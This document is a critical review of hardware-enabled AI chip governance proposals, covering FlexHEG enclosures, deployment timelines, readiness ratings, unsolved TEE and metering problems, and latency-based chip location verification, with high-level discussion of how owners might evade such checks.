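The biggest change is in how much security the design needs. The memo called it essential that nobody could bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without destroying the device. Petrie and Aarne instead set different requirements for verification and enforcement. They considered tamper-evident hardware sufficient for verification, which means proving what a chip has already done, as long as large-scale tampering could not go unnoticed. They wanted tamper-responsive hardware for enforcement, which means guaranteeing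 what a chip will do in future. They made the tamper-evident version their first project. The interim report had already mentioned tamper evidence as an option where inspections are possible.

The change reverses one of the memo's selling points, that local checking would remove the need for chip registries, location checks "or even human inspections". The April 2025 design relies on random inspections, national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. This makes the engineering claim more credible but the diplomatic claim harder to defend, because a state that refuses inspectors can't use the easier version.

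In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether nation-state attackers could compromise the best secure enclosures. Eight months later, in an almost identical passage, Petrie and Aarne wrote that such attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though the cost per device was still hard to estimate. They also added an appendix on threat models, which distinguishes domestic regulation, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and protection against theft. In it, they warn that a state taking part in the design could plant subtle weaknesses, for example by steering the choice of enclosure material towards one that a particular laser can defeat.

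These changes are at most consistent with Chris Rohlf's objection, published in April 2024, that a determined state could usually overcome physical protection. The 2025 report does not cite him or credit any reviewer with the new wording. The acceptance of tamper evidence also has a simpler explanation. Aarne co-wrote the January 2024 CNAS report, which already suggested that tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors can visit, so he may just have brought FlexHEG closer to a view he already held.

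Some of the supporting evidence improved too. The interim report estimated that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would use about 3% of the chip's computing power. A footnote cited "Claude and wikipedia" for one input, the number of operations per byte. Petrie and Aarne rebuilt the estimate from the steps of the encryption algorithm and added the computation needed for authentication, which the interim report had omitted. They multiplied 900 billion bytes per second by about 75 operations per byte, divided by the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and again got about 3%. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%.

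### Working the 2027 deadline

Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals, up from 18 in the interim report, in six groups: guarantees about past and future work, security, updatable rules, freedom from backdoors, a low burden on developers, and deployment by 2027. They roughly consider the burden acceptable if it adds 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% if leaders strongly support the scheme. The interim report included a table assessing its design against each of its 18 goals, but the 2025 report has no such assessment, although that would have been a natural place for a readiness rating.

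The deadline comes from companies' plans to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, because AI development might continue on the same hardware for years afterwards. But Petrie and Aarne's own figures show that chips with FlexHEG built in could hardly have replaced older ones in time. They estimated that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. They also estimated, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, that older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development.

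- Fastest case: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
- Slowest case: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The timeline starts when the manufacturer begins active work. If Nvidia had begun the month the report came out, FlexHEG chips would have replaced the other chips between the end of 2028 and early 2033. To finish by the end of 2027, Nvidia would have had to start by about April 2024 in the fastest case, which was four months before the memo, and by about the beginning of 2020 in the slowest.

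Both inputs are uncertain. Petrie and Aarne call the design time a rough estimate. They note that Nvidia does not publish its schedules and that some sources give three years for a major change. Using three years narrows the total to between 5.7 and 6.9 years. The replacement time depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. They estimate that Nvidia's installed computing power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that continues and all the growth comes from new chips, the old chips will provide about a tenth of the computing power after 2.7 years. If growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, reaching that share will take about five and a half years.

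However, the goal in the report's table is readiness for large-scale deployment, so "deployment by 2027" need not mean that the new chips have replaced the old ones. A manufacturer could meet the goal by shipping its first FlexHEG chips, which could have happened in 2026 at the fast end of the design estimate. That would still leave a large stock of unmonitored chips, and a treaty partner would care about those at least as much as about the new ones.

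### Retrofitting

Petrie and Aarne propose to avoid the delay by retrofitting. A separate firm could make the FlexHEG parts and fit them to existing chips, without waiting for a new chip design or for old chips to go out of use. They prefer to use the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Modern NICs already have encryption hardware and programmable processors, and some operators, such as Amazon, replace standard NICs with their own. An enclosure around a whole server tray or rack would be quicker to develop than one shaped to a particular chip.

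Their plan would cost $10 million to $100 million and has four projects:

- a tamper-evident enclosure, at 2 to 10 person-years
- a trustworthy guarantee processor, at 2 to 4 person-years to study existing components and 10 to 40 to design an open-source one
- an accurate record of the operations in a job, at about 24 person-years
- automatic checking of that record against rules, at 4 person-years for basic rules and 10 or more for sophisticated ones

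With basic rules only, the total is 42 to 82 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system. They expected the enclosure to be usable within one to three years and recommended testing by a red team. For the whole system, they estimated two to four years if integration was straightforward. Counting from April 2025, that means between April 2027 and April 2029. If integration was hard, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to build FlexHEG in, and the longer estimate would apply again. Retrofitting would therefore meet the 2027 goal only if it took close to two years.

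It is also less secure, because a part added later is easier to disconnect than one built into the chip, and someone could divert chips before the part is installed. A NIC also doesn't carry all the data that chips exchange. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips communicate over direct links, so a guarantee processor on the NIC would have to read the chips' memory by another route. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings, and that Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

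Repairs are another difficulty, since a sealed enclosure works best if nobody opens it. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around a whole rack would need spare chips inside it, or a repair procedure that an owner could not use as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne listed maintenance frequency among the topics that still needed investigation.

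### What was built

The documented hardware is much simpler than the design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They said it would give other researchers a starting point but was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside at high resolution. Neither report gives test results for the hardware.

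Measuring power is useful to the scheme because an owner can hardly falsify the readings without making physical changes. But a prototype that does this shows only that one kind of input is available, not that a guarantee processor can follow a large training run or that an enclosure can keep an attacker out. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks. Going by that account, the hope expressed in the memo that every component would reach TRL 7 had not been met by the end of 2025. It is harder to say whether the forecast of "compelling prototypes" failed, since a sympathetic reader could count the power-measuring device as one.

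A public review of the forecast would have settled what its authors meant. The 2025 report came out eight months before the forecast fell due and does not mention it. Ansari's paper, which came out three months after the due date, does not discuss it either. The memo's version number, 1.2, suggests that its authors had already revised it, but the memo has no list of changes. A note early in 2026 on what they had built, and on whether the consolidated effort had taken place, would have taken little effort to write and would have given later forecasts a track record.

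### An outside rating

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, including FlexHEG. The table shows how the scale's four categories correspond to TRLs.

| Category | TRLs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud providers' billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
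| Near-term | 4–6 | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | FlexHEG, on-chip metering, proofs of training, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Shared cryptographic control of training runs, on-chip limits on networking |

Ansari collected the mechanisms from the literature of 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped, and rated each by its most advanced publicly documented state. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari rated FlexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The least mature mechanism was shared cryptographic control, under which a large training run could begin only after several governments had signed their approval. Ansari found no prototype of it and no settled answer to basic questions such as what happens when one government fails to respond. Ansari also rated remote disablement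 as speculative, but for political reasons, which a technology readiness level does not measure.

Ansari's lower rating is compatible with the one FlexHEG's supporters gave. The memo rated parts of the mechanism, at levels up to TRL 6, the top of Ansari's "near-term" category. Ansari put the whole mechanism at TRL 2 or 3, and a complete system can easily be less mature than most of its parts. Ansari's rating is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know whether FlexHEG is available.

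Ansari's scale differs from NASA's at both ends. Ansari uses TRL 1 for concepts without a clear route to implementation, but NASA places a technology at TRL 2 once somebody has identified a practical use for it, as they have for shared control over training runs. At the other end, NASA places a prototype that works in its operating environment at TRL 7, and Ansari would label it "currently deployable". If FlexHEG had met the memo's target, it would have received that label while still years from widespread use.

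The rating is also less independent than it looks, because much of Ansari's evidence comes from the proposers. The entry on FlexHEG quotes their confidence that some variant is feasible and their view that high physical security "could take several years". In the interim report of August 2024, the proposers ended the sentence about feasibility by calling for research into whether enough security was affordable. In the passage Ansari quotes, they concede in the next sentence that early versions "may need to compromise on security", so Ansari was evidently using another version of the text. An outside rater who relies on the proposers' documents can notice that a prototype is missing, but will have difficulty noticing that an estimate in those documents is wrong.

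Ansari does add some engineering judgement, for example about a different design by Petrie, which spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Based on experience with smart cards, Ansari thought 40,000 looked tight once designers added protection against power analysis and voltage attacks. The objection is reasonable but doesn't undermine the claim that the design needs little chip area. The blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, and blocks three times as large would use 1.5%.

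A second reader might also have caught a mistake in Ansari's claim that the published literature had not yet addressed the performance overhead of routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. The interim report had published its 3% estimate for encryption in August 2024, and Petrie and Aarne had extended it the following April. These rough figures don't measure added delay, so the question was still open, but the literature had begun to address it. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of published work, with no formal survey of experts or independent readiness review, and that secret or proprietary work may be further ahead.

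Ansari's rating came a year after the last of the three FlexHEG texts, so it can't have influenced any of them. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund research into mechanisms that still need it, and not to pass laws that assume those mechanisms exist. Ansari also estimated that distributed training and new chip factories abroad could erode the leverage of today's chipmakers by about 2032 (pessimistic) or 2036 (optimistic). If a manufacturer had started work on FlexHEG when Ansari's paper appeared, Petrie and Aarne's figures imply that FlexHEG chips would displace older ones between the end of 2029 and early 2034. The later date would be about two years too late under Ansari's pessimistic estimate.

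## Lists of unsolved problems written with hardware security academics

Ansari rated FlexHEG largely from its proposers' own documents. People who build or break secure chips for a living would be more likely to notice errors in those documents. The 2025 report by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues has such people as co-authors, and much of it covers unanswered questions. A 2024 catalogue covers AI governance as a whole and includes nine questions about hardware security. Both texts are dated, so readers can check whether the lists limited what their authors claimed and what happened to the questions afterwards.

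### Who wrote the 2025 report

O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop, which they describe in one sentence as a meeting of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. They don't give the number of participants, the agenda or any points of disagreement, whereas RAND's proceedings at least record that 13 experts considered four options. Readers can't tell which questions came from the workshop and which the authors added later.

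Six of the ten authors are hardware security academics: Vincent Immler (Oregon State), Aydin Aysu (North Carolina State), Kanad Basu (Texas at Dallas), Shivam Bhasin (Nanyang Technological University), Stjepan Picek (Radboud) and Ankur Srivastava (Maryland). Aidan O'Gara was at Oxford, Will Hodgkins at the Center for AI Safety, and James Petrie at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and gives grants. Gabriel Kulp belongs to both groups, with affiliations at RAND and Oregon State. O'Gara, Kulp and Hodgkins are joint first authors, which usually means that they did most of the work, so the hardware security specialists probably did not lead the paper despite being the majority.

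Three authors had worked on designs that the report discusses and cites. Kulp co-wrote the RAND paper that introduced the fixed set, Petrie designed an offline licensing scheme, and Immler helped develop a tamper-resistant envelope that needs no battery.

### From mechanisms to components

The report describes earlier work, technical details, attacks and open questions for each of four mechanisms. It lists four questions on verifying training and use, seven on verifying how a cluster is connected, eight on location and five on licensing. A later chapter covers eight components that the mechanisms share, such as secure memory, real-time clocks and offline power, which reveals hidden dependencies. For example, secure memory holds the private key in a location check and the device number in a licensing scheme, so a flaw in it could defeat both.

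The sections on attacks are uneven, but the one on cluster limits describes a serious problem. An owner could split a training run between supposedly separate clusters and pass the combined results through a few compromised chips that act as a bridge. Chris Rohlf wanted the cost of an attack to grow with the number of chips, but this attack only requires defeating the bridging chips. If defeating one chip costs $10,000, defeating every chip in a cluster of 10,000 would cost $100 million, while defeating 20 bridging chips would cost $200,000.

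The section on licensing is less critical. It starts with three attacks that the licence's signature, serial number and device number already prevent. It then covers tampering with the meter, bypassing the throttle and cutting the power in a single paragraph, which offers no solutions. It does at least include these harder attacks, but an outside reviewer would probably have started with them.

### First component: trusted execution environments

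In these schemes, a TEE could run a regulator's tests on a model without revealing the model to the regulator or the tests to the operator. It could also sign a count of the chip's operations and the replies that servers time in a location check.

All three jobs depend on a private key that exists nowhere else. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer a device that generates its own keys, because if a manufacturer creates the key elsewhere, copies it onto the device and deletes the original, someone may have kept a copy. The public key would go into a registry, so a verifier could match the chip's signature to an ownership record.

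The paper also lists gaps in existing trusted execution environments (TEEs). Their physical security does not address untrusted operators or uninspected sites. TEEs may also share resources such as cache memory with the rest of the chip, and attackers commonly exploit this sharing to infer secrets. Possible remedies include giving the TEE separate resources, formal verification (a mathematical proof that the design behaves as specified) and chips that run everything inside the TEE, so that no untrusted program runs beside it.

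It is also unclear how much access a TEE needs to tell whether a job is AI training. The chip's performance counters may be enough, or the TEE may need to read the application's memory. More access means a greater risk of leaks and more places to attack. A TEE on one chip also reveals little about a training run on thousands, so researchers would have to work out how TEEs on many chips could jointly produce one authenticated report.

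O'Gara and colleagues question whether these schemes need a TEE. A small cryptographic module combined with secure meters might be enough for counting operations, and engineers can verify a simple module more thoroughly. Such advice from specialists is especially valuable because it affects both what a proposer should build and how cautiously to describe it.

### Second component: secure meters

Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips. A secure meter would have to keep its count out of the user's control and allow a reset only in approved circumstances, such as a licence renewal. The report lists five quantities to count: memory transfers, transfers off the chip, arithmetic operations, total instructions, and use of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

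It also sets three research tasks: adapting existing counters to these quantities, preventing resets, and protecting the readings on their way to other parts of the chip. The third matters because a TEE will sign whatever reading it receives, so protecting the TEE achieves little if an attacker can alter the reading before it arrives.

A meter must also keep its count when the power fails. Another component, the monotonic counter, stores this count, which can only go up. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip can't save every change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value when the power goes off.

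Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and leave nearly an hour of work unrecorded. The chip could instead round the count up every time it starts, but the paper considers this unsuitable for quantities that change quickly. A rough calculation supports that view. If the chip saved hourly and added a full hour at each start, it would overcount by about half an hour per restart on average. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had restarted the chips, the meter would have overcounted by 233 hours, or 18% of the run. An error that large would make a precise cap hard for a regulator to enforce.

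### Questions 72 to 80

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list 101 research questions on subjects that range from training data to environmental impact. Numbers 72 to 80 concern the security of computing hardware. Most of them reappear in the 2025 report in a more specific form. ("AI accelerators" are chips designed for AI work, such as the H100.)

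| No. | Question | Treatment by O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | How can hardware-enabled governance secure a whole cluster? | Separate questions on TEEs across many chips and on limits to connections |
| 73 | How can code and model weights run only with a licence that the chip verifies? | Licences for an amount of work on one chip, not for particular code |
| 74 | How can governance firmware change on a running chip without exposing it to attack? | A narrower question about remote changes to connection limits |
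| 75 | How secure are existing TEEs on AI accelerators? | Physical security unsuited to untrusted operators; a call for rigorous testing |
| 76 | How can tamper protection meet the performance demands of high-end chips? | Heat, repairs and false alarms as the main obstacles |
| 77 | How secure is existing tamper protection? | A call for tests on AI chips, or on reprogrammable chips if manufacturers won't cooperate |
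| 78 | How could tamper protection include self-destruction? | Several options, from deleting the key a chip needs to start to physically breaking the chip |
| 79 | How could anyone prevent the use of high-end chips to train foundation models? | Limits on connected chips, which decentralised training may weaken |
| 80 | Can enforceable mechanisms allow exports under set conditions? | Location checks and licences, each with its own questions |

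Reuel and colleagues began their list by searching the literature for technical work on AI governance, but found no matching titles or abstracts. They then searched more broadly for the aims and problems of AI governance, compared existing rules with available technology, and drafted a set of categories and problems. Five experts tried to find faults in the draft. Reuel and colleagues then held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners across all the subjects, and compared the result with earlier classifications. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists to test the result against.

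This is a thorough way to find gaps in a broad field, but it gives less assurance about hardware. The description of the method lists the experts' fields as AI, governance or "relevant technical fields", without mentioning hardware security. The 33 authors include Aarne, Fist and Heim, who helped write the CNAS and RAND reports of January 2024. The hardware pages cite those reports for several doubts, including the limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. So the list largely repeats the proposers' own caveats, which is still useful because many readers of the catalogue will never read the original reports.

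### Whether the questions reach the summary

A list of unsolved problems can qualify a paper's main claim, or it can appear at the end and leave a confident summary unqualified. The abstract by O'Gara and colleagues partly qualifies its claim. It states that hardware-enabled mechanisms "can support responsible AI development", then ends with the open questions and the need for further research. The executive summary includes a paragraph on open challenges, which says that robust protection against tampering, possibly even by states, is essential. The conclusion calls the mechanisms "especially promising" but says their potential depends on answers to "several critical open questions".

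Someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion will learn that important problems remain, but not the most damaging details, which are that current TEEs are unsuited to untrusted operators and that a few compromised chips could defeat a limit on cluster size. The statement about TEEs is in the components chapter, near the end. O'Gara and colleagues presented the work with the same abstract in July 2025 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

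Reuel and colleagues state the limits of their work where readers will see them. They refer to open problems in the title, make "no claims about the feasibility of developing solutions" in the introduction, and call the use of hardware mechanisms for governance "largely unproven" in a two-page brief for policymakers. The brief is an appendix, but it makes sense on its own and is the part that a legislator's staff would read. Caution was easier for them because they were not proposing a mechanism. Their disclaimer covers every question equally, so it doesn't help a funder distinguish a problem that needs a year of engineering from one that may have no solution.

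A list of unsolved problems can also fail to reach a closely related organisation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which claimed "Proven Technology", is the advocacy group associated with Hodgkins's employer. If it had linked to the eight open questions about location verification in Hodgkins's own report, lawmakers could have seen what still needed proof.

### Three questions followed to 2026

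Question 75, on the security of existing TEEs, has a partial answer. Reuel and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how secure TEEs on AI accelerators were, because independent testing was lacking. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) then examined the H100's confidential computing mode in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer much of the design because Nvidia keeps most of it closed. Nvidia named one internal processor as handling attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents. The researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia, but their threat model excluded sophisticated physical attacks.

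In October 2025, other researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD and, through them, Nvidia's GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel (2025) replied that such attacks remained outside the scope of its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigations, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

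Those replies may be acceptable to a company that rents computing from a reputable cloud provider, but they are not acceptable for governance, because a chip's owner can usually physically access the hardware. The answer to question 75 is therefore no where the owner has that access and the skill to use it. The question is still open for attackers who can only reach the system remotely.

The weakness also lay outside the area the list had highlighted. Reuel and colleagues recommended research on the GPU's TEE and the features it relies on, and gave the GPU's system processor as an example. But Nvidia's confidential computing also needs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues explain that anyone who compromises that virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. Neither list mentions this dependency in its section on TEEs, even though one of them had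 six hardware security specialists among its authors.

The second question, how TEEs could work across many chips, has narrowed. O'Gara and colleagues thought this would probably require encryption hardware on the direct links between GPUs, which they expected in later chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves both those links and the GPU's memory unprotected, and that its successor, the B100, encrypts both. At the time, no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode, so its costs were hard to measure.

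By August 2026, researchers were measuring the performance of confidential computing on Blackwell, the B100's chip family. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and release the session keys only after attestation succeeds. The basic function now exists for linked GPUs, but O'Gara and colleagues had asked about verifying AI training across many servers, and encrypted links alone don't provide that. The attestation also includes a report from Intel's TDX, one of the TEEs that the October 2025 research defeated.

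Most progress on Question 76, on fitting tamper protection to powerful chips, has been theoretical. The thermal calculation for FlexHEG was encouraging, but according to Ansari, nobody had built the design as of April 2026.

Calculations about heat are not enough, because enclosures can also give false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster with 16,000 enclosed chips would have 160 a year, or about three a week. At that rate, alarms that pause a chip would be a nuisance, but if each alarm destroyed the chip, a possibility raised in question 78, the operator would lose 160 chips a year. O'Gara and colleagues call for high reliability but do not propose an acceptable false alarm rate.

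### Narrower claims in later proposals

In April 2024, Petrie thought that some existing chips might support offline licensing "within a year". A year later, he and his co-authors listed as an open question how suitable secure boot, which checks a chip's firmware when it starts, was for protecting licences. They described research on AI licensing hardware as "nascent" and did not estimate how long development would take.

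According to the abstract, insights from the workshop informed the open questions, so the list is a documented result of review. Nobody attributes the missing estimate to the workshop, so its absence is only consistent with an effect of review. A survey of four mechanisms is also less likely to include dates than a paper about one.

Petrie also became more doubtful about secure enclosures between the FlexHEG texts of August 2024 and April 2025. During that time he was working on the O'Gara report with Immler, who specializes in this kind of enclosure. This makes Immler's influence more plausible than Rohlf's, but the change is only consistent with that influence and doesn't prove it.

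The attacks of October 2025 came too late to affect either text. In April 2026, Ansari gave a lower rating to remote attestation that must withstand a state. That is consistent with the attacks, but Ansari was rating other people's proposals, so it does not show that any proposers scaled back their claims. The draft verification design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and does not rely on TEEs.

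Careful proposers had little to retract. A CNAS endnote had already quoted Nvidia's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks in December 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues had warned about untrusted operators the following spring. The attacks matter more for proposals that treat a TEE in a commercial chip as sufficient security. Anyone defending such a proposal now has to answer a published result, not only a general warning.

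### Co-authorship as review

Hardware specialists who coauthor a paper can change it before anyone cites it. Their influence on the O'Gara report is easiest to see in technical details that a policy researcher working alone could easily have missed. The report defines "tamper-proof" relative to the abilities and budget of the relevant attackers, so the word has no meaning without a threat model. It also warns that the microscopes and ion beams used to study and alter chips are getting cheaper, and that methods manufacturers need to find faults also help attackers.

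There is almost no evidence of what co-authorship changed, because no earlier draft is public and the report doesn't state who wrote which part. The specialists may have removed serious errors, or supplied a chapter and left the policy authors' conclusions unchanged.

Co-authors also share a project's aims. O'Gara and colleagues assume that large-scale computing should be governable and verifiable, and they ask how hardware could help. Academics have a further reason to favour this framing, because problems that look both important and solvable attract research money. The report calls Immler's envelope a promising direction for research, and it may well be, but he has a stake in that judgment. None of the ten authors was assigned to argue, as Rohlf did, that a determined state would defeat these protections whatever the research achieved.

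A long list of authors does not solve this. Reuel and colleagues state that authorship does not imply endorsement of the whole paper, except for the two lead authors. This is honest, but it means that readers can't assume the other 31 authors endorse any particular question. The paper also thanks one reader for feedback that "significantly improved the paper's rigor", but doesn't explain what changed.

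Co-authorship with specialists is better for correcting technical details than for testing whether a project should continue. A short statement of contributions would show which claims the specialists had checked. Publishing a signed comment from an outside specialist with the paper would give readers a judgement from someone with no stake in the project.

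## Chip location verification under expert interview and independent test

Proposers can also consult outside specialists without making them co-authors. An unsigned memo on location verification draws on interviews with seven professors and names them all. Others have since tried parts of the idea on real chips, and Congress has come close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Comparing texts from before and after these events shows which claims about readiness became more exact.

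### How timing limits distance

In a location check, a landmark server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare a reply in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the network equipment and signing add time.

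An owner who delays the reply by 4 milliseconds raises the limit from 1,000 to 1,400 kilometres. The larger circle still contains the chip, so delay can make the result less precise but not false. A faster signal could make the result false. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a regulator who wanted to be safe against them would have to treat 10 milliseconds as a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

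Response times can't verify a chip's location if the owner can extract the chip's private key. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and copies its key to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur. The computer answers a nearby server within a millisecond or two, so the server correctly calculates that a machine with the key is in Kuala Lumpur, even though the chip is in Shanghai.

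### False alarms

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method in their 2024 IAPS paper with measured delays between cities. A signal took 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way from Tokyo to a landmark in Osaka. A chip with that delay would be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, so a chip with that delay could be up to 4,848 kilometres away, and the regulator could not rule out China.

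The result for Tokyo depends on the assumed speed. At 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit grows to about 1,400 kilometres, which is more than the roughly 1,360 kilometres between Osaka and Shanghai. A regulator who used this safer speed could no longer clear a chip that really is in Tokyo without a closer landmark. Brass and Aarne had experimented with real ping times and thought that using the safer speed might fail to clear chips in more than half of cases, even with a landmark fairly close by. They called these failures false negatives because the test does not confirm a permitted location, while other writers call them false positives because they look like smuggling.

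Nearby borders make the problem worse. Seoul is about 38 kilometres from North Korea, so a server there could rule out North Korea only if the chip answered within 0.38 milliseconds. China is about 390 kilometres away, which allows 3.9 milliseconds. According to Microsoft's latency figures for mid-2024, a typical round trip between its two South Korean cloud regions took 10 milliseconds, which shows only that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A landmark in one region would therefore raise false alarms about correctly located chips in the other, so each region would need its own landmark.

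One possible remedy is for the server to time an ordinary ping to the network address where the chip is supposed to be, and then time the signed challenge. Congestion on the route affects both, so subtracting the ping time from the challenge time removes most of its effect. The server also subtracts the chip's signing time, which the manufacturer can measure beforehand. The remainder is the delay between the stated address and the chip. If the ping takes 10 milliseconds, the signed exchange 10.8 and the signing 0.7, the remaining 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 10 kilometres of its stated address. If the chip were 1,300 kilometres away, at least 13 milliseconds would remain.

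This remedy is less secure than the original method. An ordinary ping has no signature, so the owner could remove the difference by setting the machine at the stated address to answer pings 13 milliseconds late. A regulator could look for this by pinging neighbouring addresses on the same network, but that relies on a judgement about normal network behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a physical limit.

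### Obstacles in the 2024 paper

Brass and Aarne separated the general task of finding a chip that could be anywhere from the narrower task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. They thought the general task still had several unresolved issues, but that location verification for the narrower task was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

Most of the attacks Brass and Aarne describe apply mainly to the general task of estimating a likely position from many landmarks. An owner can shift that estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. They cite research in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In other research, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 kilometres.

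They also worried about private lines on "dark fibre" (spare cable for rent), which avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. They estimated that a line from Kaliningrad, Russia, to Gdansk, Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and said many potential adversaries probably already had access to such lines.

They accepted that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around the checks, but argued that even an insecure check would catch some cheaters, just as a spam filter stops the cruder messages. They left open who would run the system, the details of the cryptography, and how many landmarks the system would need.

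The one-page executive summary leaves out most of this. It describes the software version as "both feasible and relatively cheap" and says the method is harder to fool than GPS. It mentions obstacles in general terms, but not the possible 50% false-alarm rate or the concession about sophisticated adversaries. A congressional aide who read only that page would have thought the paper made a stronger claim than it does.

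The nine people thanked in the paper for discussion and input include Heim, Fist, Kulp and Petrie, who had all written proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms. This review therefore had the same weakness as CNAS's.

### The interview memo

The later memo is also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The seven professors are Ari Juels of Cornell, Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University, AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton, Katharina Kohls of Ruhr University Bochum, Yong Liu of New York University, and Nicolas Christin and Zachary Weinberg of Carnegie Mellon. According to a note at the top, they did not write the memo, and readers should not take it as a statement of their views.

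The memo names the people its writers consulted but not the writers, and it has no date. It cites a CNAS paper of 11 December 2024, so the writers finished it after that, and a copy existed by November 2025. It builds on Brass and Aarne's paper, but that does not show that IAPS wrote it. Anyone who found an error would not know whom to ask for a correction.

| Point of comparison | Paper by Brass and Aarne, 2024 | Interview memo, after 11 December 2024 |
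|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Seems both feasible and relatively cheap" | "Practical, implementable" |
| Delay converted to distance by | A physical speed limit | A curve fitted to measured delays |
| Accuracy | About 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method | Median error under 100 km |
| Landmarks | Several dozen at most for the anti-smuggling version | No total; cites studies with 80 in Europe and 450 in the US |
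| Private fibre | Probably not a considerable challenge for a determined adversary | Requires "significant resources" and risks detection |
| Unsolved problems | A closing section of open questions | Scattered caveats |

The headline became more confident after the interviews. The accuracy figures give some support, but a median error under 100 kilometres means that half of the errors could be larger. In the European study, researchers drew their 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines, which is a much easier setting than locating a chip in a data centre in a country with few landmarks. The memo states that accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation", but only in the body.

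The fitted curve reduces false alarms. Landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the system uses the results to estimate the greatest distance each delay could represent. It sets the curve so that about 95% of the observations fall below it. This allows for slow internet connections. In Brass and Aarne's example, the signal between Tokyo and Osaka, which are only about 400 kilometres apart, covered about 86 kilometres per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre.

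However, the limit is then statistical, and an attacker can beat it. Suppose the curve allows 120 kilometres per millisecond, one way, and a chip is 900 kilometres from a landmark. A straight private line could carry the chip's reply in 4.5 milliseconds. The system would conclude that the chip was at most 540 kilometres away, which is at least 360 kilometres too short. Under the physical limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond, it would correctly conclude that the chip was at most 900 kilometres away, so the private line would not help the owner.

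The memo's system is therefore more exposed to private fibre than a system with the physical limit, yet the memo's writers worry less about it than Brass and Aarne did. They provide no price or experiment to support their judgement. One of the professors may have given them a good reason, but the memo does not attribute it to anyone.

The 95% curve can also wrongly exclude the chip's true position. If each landmark has a 5% chance of setting its limit too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The system must therefore tolerate some disagreement among landmarks. The writers recommend a published method, by Sheng and others, meant to work even when some landmarks are faulty or controlled by an attacker. They would also use the fastest of about 20 pings and flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

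The memo is clearly better than the 2024 paper on how the system would work in practice:

- Firewalls usually block pings from outside, so chip owners would have to change their network settings.
- Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server would have to relay the signed messages without being able to copy the key.
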